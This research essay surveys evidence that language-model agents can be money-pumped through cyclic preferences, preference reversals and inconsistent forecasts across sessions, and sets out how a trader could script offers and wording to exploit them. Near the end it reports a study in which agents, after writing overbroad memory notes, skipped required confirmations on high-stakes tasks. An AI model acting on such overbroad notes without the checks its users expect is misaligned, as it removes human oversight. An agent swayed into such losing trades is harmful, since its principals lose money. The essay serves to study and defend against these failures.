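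An agent that knows the later offers avoids the pump, because it can see that choosing C will lead to A less two cents, and so it chooses A. The rule's defenders have used this reply, since they too assume that the agent knows its trades in advance. But one of them has since become less convinced that this assumption is reasonable for predicting how advanced artificial agents will behave, and he concedes that the two-cent pump seems to work without it. That would give developers some reason to expect such agents to have transitive preferences, though he also mentions considerations against expecting this.

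Oddly, foresight can also lead the agent to pay to avoid having more options. If choosing A at the start costs one cent, the agent will pay it, because A less one cent is better than A less two cents. Yet if no later swaps were on offer, it might have taken C for free. A critic thought this was close enough to exploitation to justify keeping the axiom of transitivity. The defender agreed that the behaviour looked irrational, but pointed out that the agent never settles for something worse than another option it could have had.

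Whoever writes the prompt decides how much information about later trades a language model gets. A tester can include the schedule of trades in every conversation and see whether the model uses it. A firm that buys laptops usually has no such schedule, because it doesn't know what its suppliers will offer next month. It can still check a proposed fee against a fixed list of values, which requires only the current holding and offer.

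## Whether inconsistencies between sessions are systematic or random

If a model's answers in separate conversations usually contradict each other in the same way, a trader can choose the direction of a money pump and plan its trades before he opens the first conversation. If the contradictions are random, neither direction works better than the other, and he can profit only by repeating offers that the model has refused.

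### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People contradict themselves in a predictable way when they choose between bets and also price them. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared safer bets, which offer a good chance of a modest prize, with riskier bets, which offer a small chance of a larger one. People often chose the safer bet but asked for more money to part with the riskier one. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

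The gamble experiment that compared models' choices with their prices tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for this reversal. Its sole author registered the plan in advance and posted the results online in May 2026. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the author describes it as still in progress.

The experiment used 28 pairs of bets, each with a safer and a riskier option of roughly similar average value, and eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better. For every pair, the model was asked three questions: which bet it preferred, what it would sell the safer bet for, and what it would sell the riskier bet for. Each question was a separate call with no memory of the others, repeated ten times in each of three prompt formats at the model's lowest and highest reasoning settings. The experiment made 25,920 calls in all.

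Let c be the share of choices that go to the safer bet, and let v be the share of pricings that rank the safer bet higher, with a tie counting as half. The measure of inconsistency is

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

The inconsistency is the probability that a randomly picked choice and a randomly picked pricing disagree. If the model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The first term covers choosing the safer bet while pricing the riskier one higher, and the second covers the opposite.

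Some of that disagreement may be noise, since a model that flipped a coin for every answer would score 0.5. The paper therefore also reports |c − v|, the least disagreement that any pairing of the same choices and pricings could produce. In the example, 80 of every 100 choices favour the safer bet but only 35 of every 100 pricings do. At least 45 of the choices must then be paired with a pricing that contradicts them, so the minimum is 0.45.

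These are the averages over the four models in the main prompt format:

| | Lowest reasoning settings | Highest reasoning settings |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Forced minimum | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The total of 48.4% is hardly better than the coin-flipper's score, so it can't show by itself that the models lean one way. The difference between the first two rows can, because it equals the average of c − v, which would be close to zero for models that contradicted themselves at random. The difference is 29 points at the lowest settings and 20 at the highest.

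The forced minimum is less reliable because sampling each answer only ten times biases it upwards. Chance can make c larger or smaller than v, and the minimum uses the absolute difference, so these errors don't cancel. For a model that answers by coin flip, the true minimum is zero, but the estimate from ten choices and ten rankings would average about 18 points. The difference between the first two rows doesn't have this bias.

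More reasoning reduced the inconsistency in all four models, most in Claude Opus 4.7 and least in GPT-5.5. It seems to have removed more of the noise than of the lean, because total inconsistency fell from 48.4 to 30.7 points while the forced minimum fell only from 34.2 to 27.1. The highest settings also produced about ten times as much visible text on average, so longer answers may explain part of the improvement, but not all of it, because Gemini improved even though its visible answers got slightly shorter.

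A few simpler explanations look unlikely. The author balanced the order of the bets, no model refused outright, and only nine responses were unreadable. The models rarely contradicted themselves on the eight pairs where one bet was plainly better, so they could compare bets when they didn't have to trade off probability against prize.

Asking for a price may draw attention to the size of the prize, which is also in dollars, while asking for a choice may draw attention to the chance of winning. The two questions may also prompt different ways of answering, each consistent by itself, or the models may be reproducing a pattern described in psychology papers in their training data. The experiment can't distinguish between these causes, but a trader could exploit the bias without knowing which is right.

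### Turning the reversal into a pump

Suppose the safer bet pays $10 with probability 0.8 and the riskier one pays $40 with probability 0.2, so each is worth $8 on average. Suppose also that the model values the riskier bet at $9 and the safer one at $7, but chooses the safer bet when offered both. The trader opens three conversations.

| Conversation | Trade | What the model then holds | Its cash |
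|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys the riskier bet for $9 | Riskier bet | −$9 |
| 2 | Swaps it for the safer bet, free of charge | Safer bet | −$9 |
| 3 | Sells the safer bet for $7 | Nothing | −$2 |

Nobody has played either bet. The model's principal is back where it started but $2 poorer, and the trader has both bets again.

The experiment doesn't show that a model would make the first trade, because it measured only selling prices. An agent may refuse to buy something at the price it would sell it for, as people often do. If this model would sell the riskier bet for $9 but pay no more than $6 for it, the trader takes in $6, pays $7 for the safer bet and loses $1. The pump works only if the model's buying price for the riskier bet is higher than its selling price for the safer one. A tester could check this by asking for buying prices in another set of fresh conversations.

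The second trade also goes a little beyond the data, since preferring one bet to another isn't the same as giving up a bet one already owns. One of the three question formats was worded in terms of ownership, though, which is closer to a real swap.

Even without knowing any buying price, a trader could get the riskier bet for $7, although the model would not sell it directly for less than $9. If the principal already owns that bet, the model swaps it for the safer one and then sells the safer one for $7. This is not a money pump, because the principal doesn't get the riskier bet back and the trader can't repeat the trades. But a firm that uses a model to recommend deals in some sessions and price them in others could lose money this way even if no trader plans it.

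### Cycles in choices alone

A preference reversal is an inconsistency between two kinds of answer. The trader in the running example asks only for choices, so he needs the choices themselves to be systematically biased.

Song and colleagues tested for cyclic preferences with gambles that psychologists had already used on people. In one set, the first gamble offers a 7/24 chance of $5.00, the next an 8/24 chance of $4.75, and so on up to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Neighbouring gambles differ so little in probability that a chooser may take the bigger prize each time. The difference between the first and last gambles is harder to ignore, so the chooser may take the better odds instead, which would make the preferences cyclic. Five such sets, with 20 ordered pairs per set, six wordings, ten random seeds and ten Llama models, gave 60,000 trials. Each trial ran separately, so the model's context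 contained no earlier choices.

They applied two tests to each combination of model, set and wording. The first was whether the majority choices fit one ranking. The second was whether the choices could come from a random draw among several consistent rankings. Choices pass the second test only if the three probabilities around any cycle add up to no more than 2, the same limit that produces the 67-cent ceiling. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them on the second test. Arbitrary choices would be unlikely to do this well, because only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities for five gambles pass the first test and 5% pass the second.

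Seven of the 11 failures came from one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of them came from one wording, which gave probabilities as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize. With so few failures this may be chance, but it suggests that averaging over wordings could hide a cycle that a trader could exploit by using only the wording that produces it.

Buchanan and Foster gave every portfolio menu its own session, and most of their twelve models gave consistent rankings for at least 95% of the scored triples. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the exception at 86%. Before testing for cycles, they averaged each menu with a version that had the two portfolios swapped, because most of the models strongly favored one position. When the two portfolios were identical, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B chose the same label almost every time.

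Averaging removes this habit from the data, but a trader who writes the offers can still exploit it. The trader can collect only small fees this way, because the habit changed choices only when the options were nearly tied.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much averaging can hide. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short stories about seven kinds of moral violation and asked which was worse. They used six levels of severity and showed every pair in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model. They read the probability of each answer from the model's first token, so chance variation between samples can't explain the cycles they found.

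In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the seven violations. The other 24 sets each contained at least one cycle. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the cycles that prevented one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, the reversal moved a violation from the worst of the seven to the second mildest. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models looked transitive, with almost the same ranking. For at least three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

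Inconsistency can therefore look random to a tester who shuffles the order but systematic to a trader who keeps it fixed. The moral judgements are of little use to a trader, because nobody paid a fee or received anything. The models also answered without reasoning first, as in the experiments by Song and colleagues and by Buchanan and Foster.

Chawla and colleagues propose an explanation that falls between systematic and random. If a model draws one of several rankings for each answer, the trader can't predict the next answer, but he can learn from many answers which option in each pair the model chooses more often. The number of rankings that best fitted a model depended heavily on the subject. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the people in the path of a runaway car but about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed about five for the people and fewer than two for jokes.

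Wasson and colleagues found little support for mixtures of consistent rankings in moral choices, since only 13 of their 60 sets could have come from one. A model can fail that test without having a majority cycle. For example, a model might always choose A over B and B over C but split evenly between A and C. Its probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 2.5, which no such mixture can produce. If it accepted swaps at the same rates despite the fee, a trader with unlimited retries would collect an average of 75 cents per conversation.

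### Improving an option and liking it less

*Incoherent Values?* tests for a different bias, in which a model prefers A to B but doesn't prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers started from statements about the state of the world and wrote a "ladder" of seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They used another model, GPT-5.5, to check the ranking and kept 100 ladders. They then compared every version with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times, ten in each order. Each question was a separate call, 4,200 per ladder, so the comparisons didn't share a context.

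If a model's values are coherent, improving a statement should not make the model choose it less often over a fixed alternative. On average, models met this standard in 59.5% of cases. They could usually tell which version of a statement was better, picking it 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly.

The table shows the share of cases in which the win rate never fell as the statement improved, for models tested with reasoning both off and on.

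| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model here except GLM-4.5, and it helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most.

The standard is so strict that a model fails if it chooses one version in 18 of 20 trials and the next better version in 17, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers reply that most win rates were close to 0 or 1, and that failures were concentrated in certain subjects, whereas noise would spread them evenly. The first point has some weight, but the second is weaker because noise causes more failures where a model's preference between the options is weak, and because the subjects at the extremes contain very few ladders. Religion,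 one of the two worst subjects, has one ladder, and "life and species", the best, has four.

Most importantly for a trader, many failures don't produce a cycle. If A's win rate against B drops from 90% to 80% when A improves, the model still prefers both versions of A to B. The trader needs the rate to start above 50% and end below it. So the share of failures is an upper limit on the share of cases he could use, and probably well above it. He would also need goods he can deliver, which rules out statements about recessions or world politics.

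### Whether more capable models are more coherent

*Incoherent Values?* responds to a 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues, which it describes as claiming that models' values become more coherent as the models get larger and more capable. The ladders don't support that claim, which would suggest that pumps that depend on cycles are a problem mainly for older and smaller models. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning. *Incoherent Values?* adds that developers often train small models on the output of large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

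The evidence is mixed. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models which of two questions they would rather answer, then had them answer the one they chose. More capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability index score and cycle rate. Removing the six models with the strongest position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60. In a second set of choices between tasks from different occupations, the same kind of filter left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

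These results may be compatible. Mazeika and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested whether choices among a fixed set of options are consistent with each other, while the ladders test whether they remain consistent when an option improves. A model could pass the first test and fail the second. For the running example, Wang and colleagues' measure is more relevant because it directly counts cycles among three options.

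But their measure mixes systematic cycles with random ones. It counts cycles in choices that models made at a temperature of 1, and apparently each model made each choice only once. More capable models also had stronger preferences, with choice probabilities further from 50%. A more decisive model produces fewer random cycles even if its systematic ones stay the same. The trend is therefore good evidence that capable models are less noisy, but weaker evidence that they are harder to pump.

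Wang and colleagues argue that it shouldn't matter whether a cycle comes from position bias or from inconsistent values, because the model is incoherent either way. This seems right about the model, but the cause matters to a firm trying to protect itself. The firm can reduce the effect of position bias by asking every question in both orders and refusing the trade if the answers differ, but this won't help against a cycle that appears in both orders.

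No published test appears to cover models released since the preference-reversal experiment of May 2026. That experiment used newer versions of Claude and GPT than Wang and colleagues did, and the models' choices still often conflicted with their prices at the highest reasoning settings. A model may therefore choose consistently among goods but be exploitable by a trader who switches between asking it to choose and asking for its selling price.

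## Whether seeing all the questions together removes the inconsistency

If a model contradicts itself only because it answers each question in a separate conversation, asking the questions together should remove the contradiction. Nobody seems to have tried this with a cycle of trades, but Andrews and Sarkar ran a similar test with bets. They asked models about related events in separate sessions and calculated how much a trader could have made from the answers. They then asked one of the models all the questions in a single query.

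### Fourteen questions about one stock

The questions were about a stock's return on the next trading day. Andrews and Sarkar gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but not the company's name. They split the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1, and asked about 14 events, which were all the combinations of these ranges except the empty one and the one containing all four.

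The study covered 15 models and 100 stock-days, two stocks on each of 50 dates. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the follow-up experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. GPT-OSS-120B came out shortly before the first date, so its training data couldn't have included the returns.

Let p_i be the probability the model states for event i, and let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. A trader who stakes b_i on event i, with a negative stake for a bet against it, can guarantee

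profit = max_b min_j Σ_i b_i (M_ij − p_i), where Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1

The trader chooses stakes totaling at most 1 to maximize his worst-case profit. If that maximum is zero, all 14 answers fit a single probability distribution.

In one particularly inconsistent case, the model put the probability of a return between −1 and 0 at 0.4000, between 0 and 1 at 0.3833, and between −1 and 1 at 0.8167. The first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 0.7833. The trader can buy a $100 ticket on each narrow range from the model and sell the model a $100 ticket on the wide range.

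| Trade | Return between −1 and 0 | Return between 0 and 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the first narrow range for $40.00 | +$60.00 | −$40.00 | −$40.00 |
| Buys the second narrow range for $38.33 | −$38.33 | +$61.67 | −$38.33 |
| Sells the wide range for $81.67 | −$18.33 | −$18.33 | +$81.67 |
| Total | +$3.34 | +$3.34 | +$3.34 |

The three tickets count as $300 of stakes, so he makes about 1.1 cents per dollar. With a third of a unit on each event, the profit is 0.011 in every outcome.

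The profit also measures how far the answers are from being consistent. Raising the first two probabilities by 0.011 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them consistent, and no set of changes all smaller than 0.011 would. Andrews and Sarkar prove that, in general, if we make the model's answers consistent while keeping the largest change as small as possible, that change equals the trader's profit.

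The three numbers in the example equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model had 60 past returns, so it may have just counted the days in each range and counted two too many for the wide one. Two other results fit this explanation. Giving the model the correct counts for the four ranges lowered the average profit, while telling it to count the days itself and then apply its judgement raised the profit substantially.

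### How much the separate answers disagreed

Across the 100 stock-days, GPT-OSS-120B's answers gave an average profit of 0.002067 per unit staked, or about $2 for every $1,000. The profit was at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 stock-days and at least 1% on six. Rounding can't explain this, because the models' answers had four decimal places, and rounding to that precision could create a profit of at most 0.00005.

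The other models did worse. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least consistent, with an average profit of 0.1994, or almost $200 per $1,000. By the equivalence above, making its 14 answers consistent on an average day would require changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points.

The answers were also less consistent when the events had more logical connections. Andrews and Sarkar compared sets of eight events that had the same number of joint events, such as two stocks both falling sharply, but different connections between them. The profit was higher when the joint events added up to one of the single-stock events, which gave the model one more sum to get right.

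An irrelevant remark could raise the profit about tenfold. The remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way", a mention of a phone battery at 70%, and a gut feeling that the probability was about 70%. The last one might cause trouble by pulling every answer towards 70%. If it pulled each answer a tenth of the way, an event at 40% and its complement at 60% would move to 43% and 61%, which add up to 104%, and the trader could sell the model both tickets for a sure profit of 2 cents per dollar staked. A trader who writes the prompts may therefore be able to create some of the inconsistency he profits from.

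### Noise between identical calls

The inconsistency in GPT-OSS-120B's answers was not mainly noise. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical every time. Averaging the five answers before calculating the profit helped only modestly.

Current models can also be quite consistent when giving written advice. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked several models 270 questions ten times each and found that GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of them consistently and Claude 4.7 answered 92.2% consistently. This is a looser standard, though, since the answers only had to support each other more often than not.

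Noise matters more when the model has to find its own evidence. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and asked it separately about real events, their negations and other related events. The probabilities should sum to 1 both for an event and its negation and for sets of three or more exclusive outcomes. Averaging ten runs cut the squared error by 76% for the pairs but by only 21% for the larger sets.

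We can use these figures to estimate how much of the error was random. If each run varies independently around a fixed average, averaging ten runs removes 90% of the random part of the squared error and none of the systematic part. Dividing the observed reductions by 0.9 gives a random share of about 85% (0.76/0.9) for negations and 24% (0.21/0.9) for the larger sets. A firm could remove most of the inconsistency on negations by averaging, but most of the inconsistency on the larger sets would remain, and a trader could plan around it.

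### Asking the questions together

When Andrews and Sarkar listed all 14 events in one query, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit fell almost to zero, to about the size of a rounding error. This makes sense because a model that works out the probabilities of the four ranges can get the other ten answers by addition.

Asking about an event and its complement in the same query lowered the profit, but asking about two events with a weaker connection raised it. An extra question can evidently distract the model as well as help it. Researchers who use language models as graders similarly worry that the verdict on one criterion may depend on which other criteria are in the prompt. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference".

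The grouping result supports part of the separate-agents view. GPT-OSS-120B is almost perfectly consistent when one query contains all the questions, and its contradictions appear when someone pools answers from separate sessions. But the sessions don't differ in their preferences as the three clerks did. Different sessions nearly always give the same answer to the same question, so the contradictions depend on the questions and hardly at all on which session gets them. This is closer to the earlier case of a model whose ranking depended on the opening offer, where it seemed right to blame the policy.

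The test by Yuan and colleagues shows that a model can contradict itself even when it sees the related questions together. The table compares four methods with a baseline in which GPT-5.1 answers each question once, in a separate call. Accuracy is measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so a negative number is an improvement in every column.

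| Method | Negations | Sets of exclusive outcomes | Events that imply one another | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten separate runs | −76% | −21% | −53% | −6.6% |
| GPT-5.1 sees the related questions, forecasts and reasoning, but answers one question at a time | −22% | −19% | −2% | −5.8% |
| GPT-5.1 sees the related questions, forecasts and rules, and answers them all in one reply | −100% | −100% | −100% | +4.0% |
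| A smaller model, trained for accuracy and consistency, answers one question at a time | −89% | −90% | −83% | −9.3% |

In the second row, GPT-5.1 was given every earlier forecast in the group, but it revised each one without access to its revisions of the others. In the third, it produced a whole set of answers at once. That query also stated the rules the answers had to satisfy, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rules and how much from answering the questions together.

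Some models may give inconsistent estimates even when the rules are stated. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that the model Spark X2.6, giving several estimates together under constraints, still broke the required order at a rate of about 19% and the requirement to sum to 100 at about 5%.

The fourth row is encouraging for developers because the trained model became much more consistent while still answering one question at a time. But its prompt included the related forecasts, which a model in a fresh context would not have.

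### Consistent answers that say very little

The third row also shows that consistent forecasts can be less accurate. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Changing both forecasts to 45% removes the contradiction, but if the first forecast was right, the change makes it wrong.

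A model can avoid Dutch books while being badly wrong. Suppose it always prices a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 99 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at 1 cent. The prices add up to $1, so nobody can make a sure profit. But if the chance of rain is 30%, anyone who knows this can sell the model rain tickets and make an average of 69 cents on each.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) found signs of this problem in small open-weight models. The test used statements about real facts and invented objects, and calculated the sure profit available from the models' answers to logically related statements. It also compared their answers to the same statement posed as a yes-or-no question in Russian and as a true-or-false question in English.

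| Model | Median profit from related statements | Mean profit from the same statement in two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.024 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 |

The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, looks almost perfectly consistent by the first measure, but it was also almost certain of nearly everything. Dragonevskiy scored the certainty of each answer from 0, for a probability of 50%, to 1, for a probability of 0% or 100%. The model scored close to 1 on most questions, and even its 10th percentile was between 0.70 and 0.94, depending on the type of question. A score of 0.70 corresponds to about 95% certainty.

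Extreme answers satisfy many rules of probability automatically, but they lose the model money when they change with the format. Although the overall median profit from the 7-billion-parameter model was low, the median was 0.43 on questions about which of two mountains is higher and 0.48 on questions about which of two rivers is longer, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of bets.

The figure of 0.15 that the paper's abstract gives as the highest profit is an average for one model. The median profit from bets on a statement and its negation reached 0.472 for the smallest model in the Russian format. The paper also proves a version of the earlier point about perfect prediction, showing that it can produce contradictions between contexts. Suppose half of all writers assert a statement and half deny it, but 75% of those who write formally assert it and only 25% of those who write casually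 do. A perfect predictor will then give the statement a probability of 75% when asked formally and 25% when asked casually. The paper gives the sure profit as 0.5, which is correct for a $1 bet in each format, but the profit is 0.25 under the paper's own limit on total stakes.

The paper has a single author, has not been peer reviewed, and had its preregistration files kept private by the author until release. Its warning about extreme answers is still sound because it follows from how the measure works. Larger models often look more consistent when asked about options separately. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), for instance, the sum of the options' probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.25 for a model with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.04 for one with 27 billion. A tester who sees such a trend should also check accuracy and how extreme the answers are.

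Extreme answers probably don't explain the ranking of the 15 models in the stock experiment. Andrews and Sarkar found that the more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and unjustified certainty would have made them less accurate.

Training a model to be consistent can also make it less accurate. When Dragonevskiy trained the smallest model to reduce the trader's profit, its probabilities stopped reflecting the facts in two of four runs. Some of the collapsed models put every answer near 50%, while others gave extreme answers that were consistent with each other but wrong. Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities kept eight of ten later runs from collapsing. Similarly, a model that ranked laptops alphabetically would be immune to money pumps but would often buy the wrong laptop.

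### From a list of bets to a chain of trades

These results suggest that a model would produce fewer preference cycles if it compared A with B, B with C and C with A in one query instead of three sessions. However, Andrews and Sarkar tested only GPT-OSS-120B with the full list, and it was already the most consistent of the 15 models, so there was little inconsistency to remove. The bets were also hypothetical. The model never held a ticket or chose whether to pay a fee for a trade, and it had no record of earlier purchases.

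A list also differs from a series of offers because the model can see all 14 events, and could reconsider the first, before answering any of them. In a visible cycle, the model answers the first offer before it sees the second, and it has already paid the first $2 by the time the third offer reveals that the trades form a circle.

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) compared these ways of asking in a simulated opinion survey. Models answered the questions in separate contexts, one after another in a single conversation, or all in one reply. For Llama 3.3 70B, the distance between the simulated answers and real people's answers was 14.7 with separate contexts, 14.2 in a conversation and 13.6 in one reply. This distance measures how realistic the answers are, not how consistent, but it shows that asking questions one at a time in a conversation is not equivalent to asking them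 all at once.

A model's earlier answers affect its later ones. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, set a model's first answer to yes or no and measured how this changed its answer to a different question about the same thing, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. The first answer influenced the second in all 22 open-weight models. It could push the second answer in the same direction or the opposite one, depending on the questions and the model.

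This influence could stop a money pump or keep it going. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) warns that a model often tries to stay consistent with a preference it stated earlier in the same chat. If a model keeps to the ranking implied by its first two swaps, it will refuse the third, and the pump will stop. But if it tends to repeat its earlier answer, two acceptances will make a third more likely.

A tester could distinguish these effects by adding a condition in which one message contains all three offers and the model answers them together. If the model refuses the full list but accepts the same swaps one at a time in a single conversation, then either it recognizes the circle too late or its earlier acceptances make it more likely to accept again. To help determine which, the tester could script the first two answers as refusals in some runs while keeping the stated holding the same.

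## What changes when the agent is given memory

With persistent memory, the third conversation in the running example could include a record of the first two swaps. How much money this saves depends on what the record contains and how the model uses it.

### Four kinds of record

The most complete record is a full transcript of the earlier conversations, from which the model could work out that the swaps form a circle and how much they have cost. This is close to a visible cycle, except that the earlier messages arrive as a document. The main problem is length. A firm that makes forty purchases a day would soon have a transcript too long for the model's context. Well before that, the two swaps with this trader would be a few lines among thousands.

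Notes that the model writes for itself are much shorter, but the model has to decide what to write before it knows what will matter. Nothing looks wrong after the first swap, so the model might reasonably write "the firm now has laptop C". That note is useless because the next prompt already includes the current holding. A useful note would have recorded that the firm gave up A and paid $1.

A ledger is a list of swaps, kept by an ordinary program, that records what went out, what came in and the fee. It is short and exact, and it doesn't depend on the model's judgement about what to write down. It fails if it has the wrong columns. Many purchase logs, for example, list only what came in, so they would never include A, which the firm owned before the trader arrived.

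A shared store is a record that several instances read and write while they run at the same time. It can reveal a circle of trades spread across those instances, but only if the entries arrive in time. Suppose the firm has three engineers, one each with laptops A, B and C, and opens three conversations in the same second. One instance swaps A for C, another swaps C for B, and another swaps B for A, each for $1. All three check the store before trading and find it empty. The firm ends up with the same three laptops and $3 less. Even if every engineer prefers the new laptop, they could have exchanged laptops among themselves for free.

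The firm can prevent this by making each instance reserve its turn before it reads the store. The trades then happen one at a time, which is slower. Alternatively, a program could hold all pending swaps for a minute and add them up before confirming any.

### What a ledger saves

Even if each conversation begins with a complete ledger of past trades, the model still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The ledger therefore helps only if the model has a rule for using it.

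One rule is to refuse any good that the principal has held before. The model pays $1 to trade A for C and $1 to trade C for B, then refuses A because A is in the ledger. The trader hasn't completed a money pump, because the principal didn't get A back, but the principal has paid $2 to end up with B, which the model considers worse than A.

A better rule is to refuse any good worse than one the principal gave up. The model pays $1 for C, which it prefers to A. It then refuses B, because the principal gave up A and the model prefers A to B. The principal ends up with C and $1 less. The model prefers this to having A and the dollar, so the principal has gained by the model's own standard. An agent with foresight would have stopped at the same point.

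| Rule | Result with a complete ledger | Result if the ledger lists only what came in |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the ledger | A and $3 less, and the trader can start again | The same |
| Refuse any good held before | B and $2 less | A and $3 less |
| Refuse to pay for a good held before, but take it back for free | A and $2 less, if the trader makes the last swap free | A and $3 less |
| Refuse any good worse than one given up | C and $1 less | B and $2 less |

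The third row shows a completed money pump against an agent with a perfect record of past trades. The model refuses to pay for A but takes it back for free, and the trader keeps the $2 from the first two swaps. The firm could prevent this by allowing a return only if the trader refunds the fees paid since the principal last held that good.

The last rule also works better when the ledger is incomplete. If A is missing, the model accepts B in the second conversation because the ledger lists nothing better that the principal gave up. In the third, the model refuses A because the ledger shows that the principal gave up C, which the model prefers to A. Under the rule that refuses goods held before, the model accepts A, which completes one lap, and refuses only when the trader offers C again.

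Longer cycles are more expensive. Suppose the model prefers each of ten laptops to the one before it, and the first to the tenth. If it refuses only goods the principal has held before, the trader collects $9 and leaves the principal with the tenth laptop. The better rule prevents the last of these swaps, but the model might still pay $8 to reach the ninth laptop. To avoid this, it should compare goods and money together, and refuse the ninth laptop if it prefers the first laptop and the $8.

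Even then, the ledger can't determine which laptop is best. Under the better rule, a principal who starts with A ends up with C, one who starts with C ends up with B, and one who starts with B ends up with A. The model's preferences are still cyclic, and the rule only stops the principal from completing the cycle.

### Retrieval can create a cycle

When a memory store holds too many notes to fit in the prompt, a program has to pick a few that look relevant. If it picks badly, the result can be worse than having no memory.

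*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether irrelevant memories change the settings a model chooses for professional tools. The model first read five or six memories about a user's private life. In one scenario, the user liked to skim novels, and the task was to merge a large product catalogue, which called for a thorough check of the data. Depending on the model, memories that reflected a trait such as impatience or thrift moved 38% to 83% of the critical settings to a worse value than the model had chosen without memory. Neutral memories did this to only 5% to 12%. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers had repeatedly rewritten the scenarios to make the effect as large as possible in GPT-5.2.

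The effect persisted when three widely used memory programs selected what to store and retrieve. The programs often dropped the personal context from a memory, which turned a private habit into a general instruction. They also retrieved irrelevant memories whose wording resembled the task.

This kind of retrieval could produce a money pump even if the model would otherwise rank the laptops consistently. Suppose the memory store has three notes about an engineer: her battery once died on a flight, poor screens give her headaches, and she is careful with money. The trader advertises C for its battery, B for its screen and A for its price. If each offer retrieves only the note that matches its wording, the model will swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and pay $1 each time. The trader's wording determines which note the model sees, so in effect he is choosing which of the three clerks to deal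 with.

Dabas and colleagues didn't test trades, so this is an inference from their results. To check how much the wording mattered, they gave each task memories written for a different task, so that the memories and the task shared no terms. The effect kept 85% of its size in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4. A trader's choice of words might therefore matter much more with some models than with others.

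### Experiments on memory and choice

Several other experiments compare how a model behaves with and without a record of earlier sessions or rounds. None of them offers the model a cycle of trades, so they provide only indirect evidence of how memory would affect a money pump.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied six recent models, including several versions of Claude and GPT-5.6. In one experiment, an agent did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then opened a fresh session and gave the agent one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks in which it should ask the user or run a check before acting. The session contained either the note, the raw transcript of the chore, or no memory.

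Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases. When given their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. Raw transcripts had a smaller effect, and the two models acted without the check in 10% to 60% of cases.

The notes were worse partly because the models broadened the instruction when they wrote it down. In a check of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. One of Sonnet's notes about its user begins "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The transcripts contained the user's exact words, so the mistake there must have come from how the models applied them.

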